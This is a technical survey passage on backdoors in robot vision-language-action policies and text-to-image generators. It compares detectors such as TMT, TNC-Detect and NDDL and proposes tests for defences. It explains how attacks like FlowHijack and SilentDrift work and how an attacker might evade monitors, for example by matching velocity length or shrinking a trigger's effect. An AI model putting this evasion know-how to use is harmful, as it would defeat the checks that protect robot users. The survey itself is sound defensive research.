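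Earlier work had found that failure detectors perform poorly in unfamiliar situations. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues set alarm thresholds from normal runs, then gave a real robot a crumpled towel or one in a new colour. Sometimes most of the successful runs set off the alarm. They suggest this is partly because the robot moved more slowly and jerkily in the new conditions, so some of the alarms may have been justified.

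*SAFE* (2025) tested failure detectors on VLA policies and held some tasks out of training. Averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark, RND's AUC fell from 0.75 on familiar tasks to 0.66 on new ones, and LogpZO's fell from 0.80 to 0.71. These declines are much smaller than those against GoBA, perhaps because the detectors had also learned from failed runs.

SAFE, the detector proposed in that paper, reads the policy's last layer and fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. It relies on failing runs of different tasks ending up in the same region of the model's internal space. A dropped pot fits that pattern. *SAFE* tested no backdoors, and it is less clear that GoBA would fit, because the policy is carrying out the wrong task competently.

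### Other policies and a real arm

*TMT* also tests GoBA on new tasks with π0.5 and VLA-Adapter in simulation, and with π0.5 on a real arm. The entries are again detection rate and false-alarm rate:

| Detector | π0.5, simulated | VLA-Adapter, simulated | π0.5, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 87.7 / 0 | 83.3 / 0.7 | 100 / 0 |
| RND | 0 / 24.7 | 6.3 / 49.0 | 100 / 0 |
| FIPER (novelty only) | 86.7 / 8.0 | 31.0 / 8.0 | 100 / 26.7 |
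| ReDiffuser | 13.7 / 6.7 | 79.7 / 1.3 | 100 / 16.7 |
| LogpZO | 0.7 / 30.3 | 1.0 / 49.0 | 66.7 / 0 |
| DUP-MS | 62.3 / 13.0 | 67.0 / 6.3 | 100 / 66.7 |
| TrustVLA | 16.0 / 42.3 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 0 / 8.3 |

TMT is the only detector that did well in all three tests, and the second-best detector varied by policy. The novelty half of FIPER nearly matched TMT on simulated π0.5 but caught 5.1% on OpenVLA-OFT, and ReDiffuser nearly matched TMT on VLA-Adapter but caught 13.7% on π0.5. A detector chosen for one policy may therefore not work on another.

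On the real arm, RND did as well as TMT, catching every triggered run with no false alarms. In the simulated tests with the same kind of policy, it caught none. This version of RND receives only the robot's state, with no information about the instruction or the objects. All four real tasks were pick-and-place, so normal motion on the two new ones probably resembled motion on the other two. If the attacker's object was somewhere the arm didn't usually go, the arm's position would have revealed the attack. RND might have missed the attack if that object had been in the carrot's usual place.

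The real test may also have been very small. The paper states 30 runs per test task, and the false-alarm rates require about 60 normal runs. But every AUC is a value that six triggered and six normal runs could give, and every detection rate is a multiple of one sixth. A detector that caught six out of six triggered runs could have a true detection rate as low as 54%, compared with at least 94% if it caught 60 out of 60.

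STRIP and TeCo are missing from the real test because they run the policy too many times per image. TMT's token score takes about 3 milliseconds.

TMT's designers adapted and ran all ten rivals, and had less reason to get good results from them than from their own detector, although TrustVLA and ReDiffuser worked well against BadVLA. *TMT* also describes the main comparison as post hoc and the results on the other simulated policies as preliminary. A post hoc comparison leaves more room for favourable choices than a test planned in advance. TMT's lead on new tasks is probably too large for these concerns to explain fully, but the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

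### Removing the backdoor

*TMT* repairs the backdoored policy by using it as its own teacher, a method called self-distillation. A frozen copy of the policy plans a movement from the scene without the trigger. The researchers carry out that movement in two copies of the scene, one with the trigger and one without, and train a second copy of the policy to plan the same movement from either view. The user doesn't need a clean model, because the backdoored one behaves well when the trigger is absent.

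Before the repair, the three backdoored policies succeeded in at most 0.4% of LIBERO-10 runs with the trigger present. Afterwards, they succeeded in more than 90% of runs with or without the trigger, and the two rates differed by at most 1.1 percentage points.

To make the repair, the user must know the trigger and have two scenes that differ only in whether it is present, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but difficult in a kitchen. The repair could follow a correct alarm, once someone has identified the object that caused it. The reported tests use the same triggers as the retraining, so they don't show whether a similar object, such as a box with a different label, would still activate the backdoor.

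### How closely GoBA matches normal motion

Of the attacks in this comparison, GoBA comes closest to being kinematically matched. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues had human operators demonstrate the malicious behaviour with the same kind of controller used for the normal LIBERO demonstrations. A policy that imitates the malicious demonstrations should reach and grasp at ordinary speeds, though nobody has measured its speed or jerk.

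The match is incomplete, since RND caught 85.8% of GoBA's triggered runs from the robot's state alone when all tasks were known. When triggered, the robot always takes the box to the right side of the work surface, where the arm may have little reason to go in most tasks. So each of GoBA's movements is ordinary, but where they lead can expose the attack to a detector that has learned where the arm normally goes.

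FlowHijack's small-offset attack would give detectors less to find, because the arm stays close to its normal path throughout. With SilentDrift, the arm stays close to that path until the final approach. The comparison includes neither attack, and GoBA's detection rates are weak evidence of how often the detectors would catch them.

TMT would have particular difficulty with FlowHijack's upside-down cup. It chooses a layer only after the token score has flagged a run, and An and colleagues argue that the backbone represents upright and upside-down cups similarly, so the token score might never flag the cup. TMT would then never choose a layer or use the score computed from it, which accounted for nearly all of its detection on new tasks. TMT could also include runs with an upside-down cup in view in its reference as normal, because, unlike Bera, it doesn't leave out failed runs.

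The main difficulty with SilentDrift, the attack by Xu, Shang and colleagues, would be detecting it in time. The drift may be over after one or two chunks, but TMT needed almost six calls on average against DropVLA, which also uses a red dot.

The policy's architecture also affects what TMT can observe. In OpenVLA-OFT, the backbone that TMT monitors also computes the actions, so a change of goal may show up in its layers. In π0.5, a separate action expert generates the actions by flow matching. TMT still caught 87.7% of GoBA's runs there, which suggests GoBA changes how the backbone processes the scene. FlowHijack instead redirects the velocity field, and TMT doesn't record that field or the intermediate actions at any generation step.

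## Image generators: detecting backdoors from the denoising process

None of the detectors in *TMT*'s comparison records how a policy turns noise into an action. Researchers have built detectors that do this for image generators, which also start from noise and refine it step by step. The best catch most triggered prompts, even on some generators that use flow matching, but the results vary a lot between attacks and between papers.

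### Triggers in the prompt

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion typically takes 50 steps to turn noise into a picture. At each step, a network receives the half-finished image and the user's text prompt and predicts the remaining noise, and the program removes part of that noise. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching instead, as π0 does.

In some early attacks on generators that take no prompt, the trigger changes the starting noise. *TERD* (2024) reconstructs a trigger by adjusting a random pattern until it fits the model's denoising behaviour. *T2IShield* (2024) points out that a trigger in the prompt leaves the starting noise unchanged, so a test of that noise can't find it. A cup in the camera image that triggers a robot policy's backdoor also leaves the starting noise unchanged, so detectors for prompt triggers are the better guide for detecting backdoors in robots.

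### Masking one word at a time

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, introduced NaviT2I. It masks the words of a prompt one at a time and measures how much the network's activity changes at the first step. For most layers, the change is the average absolute difference between the layer's outputs:

$$\delta_\ell(c, c') = \frac{1}{n_\ell}\,\lVert A_\ell(c) - A_\ell(c')\rVert_1$$

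Here $c$ is the prompt, $c'$ is the prompt with one word masked, and $A_\ell$ is the $n_\ell$ outputs of layer $\ell$. NaviT2I adds up the changes over the layers and flags the prompt if one word's total is unusually high. Suppose masking "dog", "couch" and "lying" gives totals of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.15, while masking an invisible character gives 0.90. The invisible character is then probably the trigger.

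Earlier detectors assumed that a trigger determines the whole image, so changing the other words would hardly alter it. That assumption fails when an attack changes only part of the image, much as STRIP's test fails when an attack adds a small offset to a robot's movement. NaviT2I requires only that the trigger have a larger effect than ordinary words.

Zhai and colleagues use the first step because the prompt has the most influence early on. When they switched prompts during a generation, the finished image followed the prompt from the early steps, even if the other prompt was active for longer. Later, the half-finished image already shows what the network should draw, so the prompt adds little. Stopping after one step also reduces the check's running time to 7% to 14% of a normal generation's. Zhai and colleagues report that NaviT2I remains effective against attackers who know how it works,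 but other researchers who retested it against ordinary attacks got mixed results.

### Jumps between neighbouring steps

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, found that a trigger can make the predicted noise jump from one step to the next. Their detector, TNC-Detect, measures the jump as

$$J_t = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert \hat\varepsilon_t - \hat\varepsilon_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

where $\hat\varepsilon_t$ is the noise predicted at step $t$ and $n$ is the number of values in it. From 500 normal prompts, the detector calculates the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the jump at each step. It raises an alarm if, at any monitored step,

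$$J_t > \mu_t + k_t\,\sigma_t$$

Suppose normal jumps at one step have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002, and $k_t$ is 4. The threshold is 0.010 + 4 × 0.002 = 0.018, so a jump of 0.025 raises the alarm. The factor $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at steps where normal jumps vary a lot to 6 at steps where they vary little.

A fixed factor of 3 would cause many false alarms because every step is another chance for one. If the jumps were independent and followed a bell curve, this factor would flag 0.13% of normal generations at each step but about 4% over the 30 steps that TNC-Detect monitors.

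The detector needs no extra generations and no access to the model's weights, only a log of the predicted noise. The table gives the AUC of both detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, as measured by Wang, Gu and colleagues:

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanBKD | always the same picture | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadT2I, invisible character | a fixed patch in part of the image | 0.954 | 0.967 |
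| BadT2I, sentence | a fixed patch in part of the image | 0.858 | 0.958 |
| EvilEdit | a zebra instead of a dog | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| PersonalBKD | a dog toy instead of a dog | 0.658 | 0.813 |

Both detectors were perfect when the trigger always produced the same picture. They did much worse when the trigger replaced one object and the rest of the image still followed the prompt. PersonalBKD mainly disturbs the middle and later steps. That would explain why NaviT2I, which uses a single early step, did worst on it.

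The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates separately, but its accuracy figures put an upper limit on them. In a test with equal numbers of normal and triggered prompts, the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks add up to twice the error rate. That sum is 27.8% for TNC-Detect's average accuracy of 86.1%, and 51.2% for EvilEdit, where accuracy was 74.4%.

### A flow-matching generator

Wang, Gu and colleagues also tested BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. TNC-Detect's AUC was 0.83 with the invisible character and 0.92 with the sentence, while NaviT2I scored 0.505 on both, which is chance. The result is encouraging for robot policies that use flow matching, but the test covered only one attack, and that attack's effect, a fixed patch, was among the easier ones to detect on the older model.

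For this test, the researchers replaced the change in predicted noise with the difference between successive half-finished images. In flow matching, that difference is the velocity multiplied by the step size. A detector that measures only the size of the difference would probably miss FlowHijack, because FlowHijack's penalty keeps the length of the velocity near normal.

Comparing successive velocities, as the original version compares successive noise predictions, might work better, because it would also register changes of direction.

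### Attackers who know the detector

Wang, Gu and colleagues tried to evade their own detector. An attack designed to keep neighbouring noise predictions similar lowered detection, but it also made the images much worse, with and without the trigger, so users would have had a reason to reject the model. A backdoor confined to the late steps, which TNC-Detect doesn't monitor, never worked. The researchers explain that those steps only refine details. When they confined the backdoor to the early steps, it always worked, and TNC-Detect's accuracy was 93% to 94%.

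Both results are less reassuring for robots. FlowHijack's magnitude penalty barely reduced its attack success, so an attacker can sometimes stay hidden without making the attack much less effective. And a change late in denoising that is too small to turn a dog into a zebra might still move a gripper a centimetre or two, which is enough to miss a bowl.

### Attention to the end of the prompt

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks how attention changes during the first few steps. The generator has an attention map for each word, which shows how strongly that word affects each part of the image. It also has a map for an end-of-prompt marker that carries a summary of the whole text. The marker's map changes faster than the average word's in normal generations, but tends to change more slowly when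 a trigger is present.

If $M_i^t$ is the map of word $i$ at step $t$, the simpler version of the detector computes

$$D = \sum_t \left( \lVert M_{\text{end}}^{t+1} - M_{\text{end}}^{t}\rVert - \operatorname{mean}_i \lVert M_i^{t+1} - M_i^{t}\rVert \right)$$

and treats a low $D$ as suspicious. If the marker's map changes by 0.5 in one step and the others change by 0.3 on average, that step adds 0.2. With a trigger, the marker's map might change by only 0.2, and the step would then subtract 0.1.

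A more elaborate version also models how the maps influence one another. Its AUC was above 0.97 for three attacks, including VillanBKD, but only 0.80 for EvilEdit and 0.61 for BadT2I. It took about 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield, which requires the full generation.

The researchers chose the monitored steps and the threshold using triggered examples of the same five attacks, though with different triggers. In practice, a defender would not have such examples. The researchers also tried a version of EvilEdit that avoids disturbing the end marker. The AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, while the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%.

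### Learning the normal path

In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to predict how a normal generation develops. Their detector, NDDL, is similar to TMT's transition score, but it predicts the change between consecutive generation steps instead of consecutive layers.

At each step, NDDL condenses the attention, the half-finished image and the predicted noise into a list of $d$ numbers, $r_t$. These describe, for example, how concentrated the attention is and how much fine detail the image contains. The network predicts the next list, $\hat r_{t+1}$, and the error is

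$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

NDDL averages the error over short windows, such as five steps, and uses the highest average as the score. Suppose the error is 0.11 at five consecutive steps and 0.01 at the other 45. The average over all 50 steps is only 0.02, but the window covering those five steps gives a score of 0.11. NDDL sets its alarm threshold using only normal prompts.

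The paper also proves that this kind of test must work if the trigger's push is large enough. Suppose the network's prediction is never off by more than $\eta$ in a normal generation, and a trigger pushes $r_{t+1}$ away from its normal course by a distance $p$. The triggered error, measured as a distance, is then at least $p - \eta$, so it is certain to exceed every normal error only if $p > 2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a push of 0.3 always produces an error larger than any normal one, but a push of 0.15 might leave an error of just 0.05, which is within the normal range. The test can therefore miss a backdoor whose push is small enough.

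Across five attacks, NDDL's accuracy was 96.8% to 99.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 97.2% to 98.7% on the larger SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, another flow-matching model, it was 91.2%, but Li, Liu and colleagues tested only one attack there. Even the best accuracy, 99.0%, is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2%. The paper doesn't report running time or any test against an attacker who knows the method.

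### Conflicting results

The same detector can do well in one paper and poorly in another. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 backdoored with EvilEdit, NaviT2I had an AUC of 0.70 in tests by Wang, Gu and colleagues and 0.955 in tests by Li, Liu and colleagues. The two teams used different prompts and trigger phrases, which may explain the gap. NDDL's accuracy on BadT2I fell to 58.7% when it used only the predicted noise, but TNC-Detect, which also uses only the predicted noise, was more than 92% accurate on the same attack and generator.

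The steps that best reveal a backdoor also differ between papers. NaviT2I uses the first step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues got their best results from the first few, and TNC-Detect found most anomalies early. When Li, Liu and colleagues compared steps for NDDL on BadT2I, the middle ones worked best and the first 15 worst. Each detector measures something different, so the best step may depend on the measurement as well as the attack. A robot's owner can't tell from these studies which of π0's ten steps to watch.

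### From images to actions

No published study appears to have tested any of these four detectors on a robot policy. Their success on images makes the approach worth trying on robots but doesn't show that it works there.

TNC-Detect and NDDL look easier to adapt because a flow-matching policy also produces a series of intermediate outputs and predictions. Having only ten steps may not be a serious obstacle, because TNC-Detect worked about as well with 20 steps as with 50, and the more elaborate attention detector was stable down to ten.

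NaviT2I relies on masking individual words in a prompt, such as "dog", while leaving others, such as "couch", untouched. A scene has no such separate units. Covering a cup may also hide part of the bowl behind it, and the cup's orientation can't be covered without covering the cup. Each covered version would also require another run of π0's three-billion-parameter backbone. The closest parallel among image attacks is a trigger defined by meaning instead of particular words. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces such an attack and describes NaviT2I and similar defences as much less effective against it.

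The attention detector has a related problem because a camera image has no end marker. It isn't clear which token in a robot policy, if any, would play the same role.

Many image backdoors force a fixed output, which makes them easier to detect. FlowHijack's fixed-pose attack resembles these, but its small-offset attack shifts whatever action would have been correct, so the output varies. That makes it more like the backdoor that replaces the dog with a zebra, which was harder to detect. The offset also probably changes the action less than the zebra changes the picture.

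The normal reference may also be less stable for a robot. TNC-Detect became much less accurate when users changed how strictly the generator follows the prompt, until the researchers measured a new reference for that setting. It worked well on new kinds of pictures, such as faces. But a robot's velocities depend on the task and the phase of the movement, and several detectors in *TMT*'s comparison failed when normal runs came from new tasks.

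A check for backdoors also has to be faster in a robot than in an image generator. A person can wait another second for a picture, but a robot that executes 25 actions from each chunk at 50 actions per second needs a new chunk every half second, and the check has to finish before the arm starts to move. Stopping an arm while it pours hot water is also more dangerous than refusing to generate a picture.

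The hardest requirement to meet is probably a low false-alarm rate. A picture takes one generation, but a robot that replans every 0.8 seconds needs 200 in less than three minutes. If errors were independent, limiting false alarms to 5% of such runs would require a rate of about one false alarm per 3,900 generations. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested 500 normal prompts per attack and Li, Liu and colleagues tested 1,000, which is too few to measure a rate that low.

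In practice, the errors would not be independent. Camera images taken a second apart look much alike, so false alarms would come in clusters. Many runs would then have no false alarms, but one difficult task could set off the alarm nearly every time. An attack that lasts 20 chunks also gives the detector 20 chances to catch it, although SilentDrift may need only one or two chunks.

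## What a defence that watches action generation would need

An and colleagues call for defences that inspect a policy's generative dynamics, meaning the whole path from noise to action. They did not build one, and nobody appears to have published one for robot policies since. The closest work, *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes a monitor for ordinary failures but does not test it on backdoors. The requirements for such a defence therefore have to come mostly from reasoning about flow matching, checked against a few measurements.

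### Does an early push last?

FlowHijack redirects the partly generated action early in flow time. An and colleagues argue that the remaining steps enlarge the resulting error, but in the simplest case of flow matching, those steps shrink it.

Suppose a scene has exactly one correct action, $A$, and the policy has learned its velocity field perfectly. The target velocity is $A-\varepsilon$, and the half-formed action is $x = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$. Solving the second expression for the noise and putting the result into the first gives

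$$v(x,\tau) = \frac{A - x}{1-\tau}$$

The velocity is the remaining distance divided by the remaining flow time, so the value reaches $A$ at $\tau = 1$ wherever it starts. Rao and colleagues derive the same velocity field.

Let the correct action be 1, the attacker's action −1 and the noise 0. If the attack redirects the field until $\tau = 0.4$, the value moves at a velocity of −1 and reaches −0.4. If the rest of the field is unchanged, the velocity is then (1 + 0.4)/0.6 = 2.33 instead of the usual 1. The value still ends at 1, so the robot takes the correct action.

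| Case | τ = 0 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Redirected until 0.4, one correct action | 0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Redirected until 0.4, both 1 and −1 plausible | 0 | −0.4 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Redirected throughout | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1 |

When only one action is correct, the error shrinks in proportion to the remaining flow time. It is 0.8 at $\tau = 0.4$, 0.4 at $\tau = 0.7$ and zero at the end. A lasting attack must therefore also change the later field or exploit a scene in which several actions are plausible. If 1 and −1 are equally common in the demonstrations, a value of −0.4 at $\tau = 0.4$ favours −1 over 1 by odds of about 2.4 to 1, and the normal later field then moves the value to −1.

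FlowHijack's small-offset attack is harder to explain this way, because it aims for a near miss rather than a second way of doing the task. Suppose normal actions vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attack aims 0.2 too high until $\tau = 0.4$. The half-formed action is then 0.08 too high, but if the field is normal from then on, the finished action is only about 0.01 too high. The attack made the robot fail in every triggered LIBERO-Goal run, so it probably changes the later field too.

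This reasoning assumes an ideal field, and a trained network can behave differently. The same weights compute the velocity at every flow time, so a change to the early field can unintentionally change the later one. The network may also receive half-formed actions unlike any in its training. If all 350 numbers in a chunk are shifted as far as in the first example, the later steps receive what looks like a noise vector of length about 31, whereas ordinary noise vectors nearly always have lengths between 16 and 21. The network may not correct such an error. With an offset of 0.2, the length stays within the normal range, so the ideal field is a better guide to the small-offset attack than to a large redirection.

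One of An and colleagues' tests is consistent with this. On LIBERO-Goal, they varied how much of early flow time the small-offset attack directly redirected. With the two shortest stretches, the robot failed in 23.9% and 57.4% of triggered runs, compared with about 5% of runs without the trigger. With longer stretches, it failed in every triggered run. They suggest that a very short stretch gives the model too little opportunity to learn the malicious field. Correction by the later steps would produce the same pattern, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

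A researcher who knows the trigger could test whether the attack depends only on the early steps of action generation or also on the later ones. They could start generating an action from the triggered image and switch to the normal image after four of the ten steps. If the final action returns to normal, the attack also depends on the later steps. Starting with the normal image and switching to the triggered one would show directly whether the backdoor has changed the field that guides the later steps.

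### Watching the path bend

In the first example, the velocity jumps from −1 to 2.33 when the redirection ends. Rao and colleagues' monitor measures such changes. If $v_k$ is the velocity at step $k$ of $n$, their score is

$$\text{accel} = \frac{n\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\lVert v_k - v_{k-1}\rVert}{\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

Over ten steps, the path that turns back to the correct action scores 10 × 3.33/18 = 1.85. The normal path scores 0 because its velocity never changes. But the path that the attack redirects at every step also scores 0, since it runs straight to the wrong action. The score would therefore detect the attack only when it fails.

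Rao and colleagues prove that the path bends only when the final action it is heading for changes along the way. This also happens in normal runs, for instance when the policy has to decide whether to close the gripper, and near the end of generation. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded six generations by a normal π0.5 controlling two arms. The velocity was fairly steady at first, but its direction changed more at the last step in all six. A monitor therefore needs a separate normal range for each step. On LIBERO, Rao and colleagues got a better measure of π0.5's uncertainty from the first five steps than from all ten. Its rank correlation with the spread of repeated samples was 0.79 for the first five steps and 0.54 for all ten.

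They tested the score as a failure detector on four policies in LIBERO and RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The other methods included ACE, the entropy half of FIPER, which measures the spread over noise samples. STAC measures agreement between successive chunks, and SAFE here reads activations in the part that generates the actions. The table gives the percentage of failed runs each method caught at a target false-alarm rate of 10%:

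| Method | π0.5, LIBERO | π0.5, RoboCasa | Lowest of eight tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path bending (accel) | 85 | 49 | 40 | 66 |
| Spread (ACE) | 85 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Agreement (STAC) | 90 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Activations (SAFE) | 80 | 83 | 23 | 68 |

These are useful results for a score that takes almost no compute, but it missed the failures that most resemble a backdoor. In one, the instruction was to turn off a burner, and the robot turned on a different one. The path stayed straight because the policy was confident. The score also missed small errors in pressing a button or placing a lid, and FlowHijack's small offset would look much like them.

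### The direction of the velocity

FlowHijack's penalty doesn't constrain the velocity's direction, so a monitor could record the whole vector, but the direction also depends heavily on the starting noise. Suppose the 350 numbers in an action chunk vary about as much as the noise, and an attack adds 0.1 to each of the 150 numbers that control the hand. The velocity vector has a length of about 26, and the attack adds a change of length 1.2, which turns the vector by less than three degrees. Drawing new noise for the same action turns it by about 60 degrees.

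A defender can remove most of this effect by converting each velocity into an estimate of the finished action:

$$\hat A = A^{\tau} + (1-\tau)\,v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)$$

*Denoising Tells When to Replan* (2026) uses the variation in such estimates across the steps to decide when a robot should make a new plan. In the failed-attack example, the estimate is −1 for the first four steps and 1 for the last six. This change is easier to interpret than a change in velocity because it is in the same units as the robot's action.

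A successful attack can make the estimate −1 at every step. The path is then a straight line determined by the noise and the final action, so it contains no more information about the attack than the finished chunk does. Recording the generative dynamics helps if the backdoor leaves the field inconsistent, but if the backdoor changes the field consistently, the defender still needs to know which action would have been right.

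### Generating the action again without an object

Covering one object in the image at a time and comparing the planned actions could also be a defence by itself, provided the starting noise is kept fixed. If covering an upside-down cup moves the planned grasp by one centimetre and covering a plate in the background moves it by one millimetre, the cup is worth investigating.

An attacker can match the velocity's length and might manage to keep the path straight, but the trigger has to change the action to have any effect, and this test measures that change. The test also handles triggers with several necessary parts, such as Syeda and Elmahallawy's Multi-Trigger, because removing any one part disables the attack.

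The closest existing defence is *TrustVLA*, although it compares evidence scores rather than planned actions. In one of its example runs, the undefended robot stalled around the patched part of the scene, while the defended one moved much as it would have without the patch. Detection methods that disturb the whole image have done much worse. In *TMT*'s simulated tests of GoBA on π0.5, STRIP caught 15.3% of triggered runs and TeCo caught 21.0%. Neither method checks which object caused a change in the plan.

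Moving the object in the image could help distinguish a trigger from a harmless obstacle. A vase affects the robot's actions mainly when it is near the arm's path, whereas FlowHijack's trigger cup worked in all three positions that An and colleagues tried. Nobody has tried this check, and it would fail if a trigger worked in only one place.

The test would miss a trigger in the robot's joint angles, and it can't remove the bowl when the task requires it. If either of two cups could trigger the backdoor, removing one would change nothing. Imperfect repainting could also change the plan by itself, so the defender would have to repaint harmless regions to learn how large such changes normally are.

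Wu and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of how long the testing would take. On a consumer graphics card, π0.5 took 61.6 milliseconds with ten generation steps, and a modified version with two steps took 22.0. That suggests about 5 milliseconds per step and 12 for everything else. Testing eight objects one after another would take about half a second, plus the time to find and repaint them. A robot that replans every 0.8 seconds could barely fit this in. It could instead test the objects before it starts to move, and again when an object appears or changes position.

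### Spread and agreement between chunks

Generating several actions from the same image requires no repainting. By the same estimate, each extra sample takes about 50 milliseconds because the policy can reuse its representation of the scene. The 32 samples that Rao and colleagues used for ACE would take about 1.6 seconds if generated one after another, but a graphics processor can compute many of them at once.

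The spread of the samples would reveal a backdoor that makes the policy unusually uncertain. FlowHijack's fixed-pose attack might instead make the samples unusually similar, so the monitor would also have to flag a low spread. The monitor would miss a constant offset, as STRIP would.

Comparing successive chunks takes less computation. If a robot plans a chunk of 50 steps and replans after 16, the last 34 steps of the old chunk cover the same period as the first 34 of the new one. A trigger that appears after the old chunk was planned can affect only the new one. With a drift of 1 mm per step, as in the earlier SilentDrift example, the two planned positions would be 3.4 cm apart by the end of the overlap. The monitor could detect this before the arm had drifted at all. SilentDrift's red dot appears as the hand nears its target, so this comparison seems well suited to detecting the attack,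 although nobody has tested it against SilentDrift.

Comparing successive plans is much less suited to an upside-down cup that was on the counter from the start, because both plans then contain the same error and agree. Plans can also change for good reasons, such as a bowl slipping or a person moving an object. STAC allows for normal variation by comparing the old plan with many new samples, which takes as much computation as ACE. It scored 6% on RoboCasa because π0.5 carried out each chunk in full before planning the next, so there was no overlap to compare.

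### Activations and the public base model

FlowHijack acts on the velocity field, so π0's action expert is a more promising place to look for it than the backbone. A monitor could learn how the action expert's activations normally change from layer to layer and from one generation step to the next, much as TMT does for the backbone's layers.

SAFE shows that these activations contain useful information about failures. But in Rao and colleagues' tests, SAFE learned from 16 successful and 16 failed runs, and a defender has no triggered runs to learn from. Its results also varied more than the path-bending score's when the researchers repeated the test with different runs. Recording activations takes little time, but learning what is normal for many tasks takes a lot of data. An attacker who knows which activations the monitor uses might also be able to keep them normal.

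A fine-tuned π0 and the public original will plan different movements in most scenes, so comparing how each plan changes when the scene changes would be more informative than comparing the plans themselves. If removing a cup moves the fine-tuned model's plan by 1 cm and the original's by 0.1 cm, fine-tuning has made the plan more sensitive to the cup, and the user can investigate why.

The comparison would miss a backdoor that was already in the original model. It would also be unreliable if the original model can't do the task at all, since its responses would then be of little use as a reference. The comparison needs a second model of more than three billion parameters in memory and four generations per object. A user could run it in advance on recorded scenes, where speed matters less, but it would find the backdoor only if the recordings include the trigger.

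### From a signal to an alarm

Every signal needs a reference for what is normal for the given scene and instruction. Learning the reference from recordings works for familiar tasks, but most of the detectors in *TMT*'s comparison failed on new tasks. Removing an object avoids part of this problem because the reference comes from the same policy in the same scene. The defender still has to know how large a normal reaction to the removal can be.

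The false-alarm rate per query has to be very low, since a rate of 0.1% over 100 independent queries would cause a false alarm in 9.5% of normal runs. The number of recorded normal runs limits how low a rate the user can ensure. If the user sets the threshold at the highest score in 50 normal runs, a new run of the same kind has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 0.1% per run would take 999 recordings.

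Rao and colleagues found another problem with using a separate threshold for each moment of a run. Successful runs end when the robot finishes, but failed runs continue until time is up. With π0.5 on LIBERO, 53% of failed runs lasted longer than any of the successful runs used to set the thresholds, so there was no real data for setting thresholds late in those runs. A backdoor that keeps a robot from finishing would cause the same problem. Rao and colleagues therefore use one threshold for a running total of the evidence.

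The defence must raise an alarm before the movement does harm. Wu and colleagues measured about 50 milliseconds between a camera's exposure and the image reaching the computer, 62 for the model and 15 for the arm's response. At 20 cm/s, the hand moves about 2.5 cm in that time, even without a check. The defence can hold the arm still while it checks the planned chunk, but this adds a pause. A check that runs while the arm moves avoids the pause but may finish too late to stop a gripper that opens at once.

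Even a perfect monitor of action generation can't determine whether a confident, consistent plan serves the user, for example when the plan targets the wrong burner. The defence therefore needs a separate check on the goal. Like the end-point filter, this check needs access to the correct target and must not share the backdoor.

### How to test such a defence

A convincing test would include FlowHijack and SilentDrift, since none of the published detector comparisons covers a working version of either. The researchers should measure the speed, acceleration and jerk of the malicious motion on a real arm, so that readers know how closely it matches normal motion. They should also:

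- fix all thresholds from normal runs before the detector receives any triggered run
- include tasks the detector has never observed
- add harmless versions of the trigger, such as an upright cup, and other new objects
- run a clean policy with the trigger in view
- report when each alarm came, relative to the first harmful movement.

The hardest test is against an attacker who knows the detector and trains the backdoor to evade it. The results should include the attack's success rate, the policy's normal performance and the detection rate, because evasion that ruins the policy is a partial success for the defence. An attacker could try to evade the object-removal test by shrinking the trigger's effect until it is no larger than that of a harmless object. Researchers would then need to measure whether such a small effect still makes the robot fail.

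### Undetectable backdoors in theory

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an untrusted company hired to train a model can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. A customer who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't feasibly find a single input where the clean and backdoored versions differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the same way, only the attacker can make an input that activates the backdoor.

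Access to the weights doesn't always help. For some simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with the full model and its training data. The proof depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, as much of cryptography does. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no test could find, even with unlimited computing power.

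These results rule out a general method that certifies any downloaded model as free of backdoors. They are less informative about the case of π0 with an upside-down cup. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 result for defenders with full access covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A pre-trained model does not meet those conditions. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a software implementation of one of the 2022 backdoors and reports that parts of it are harder to achieve in practice than the theory suggests.

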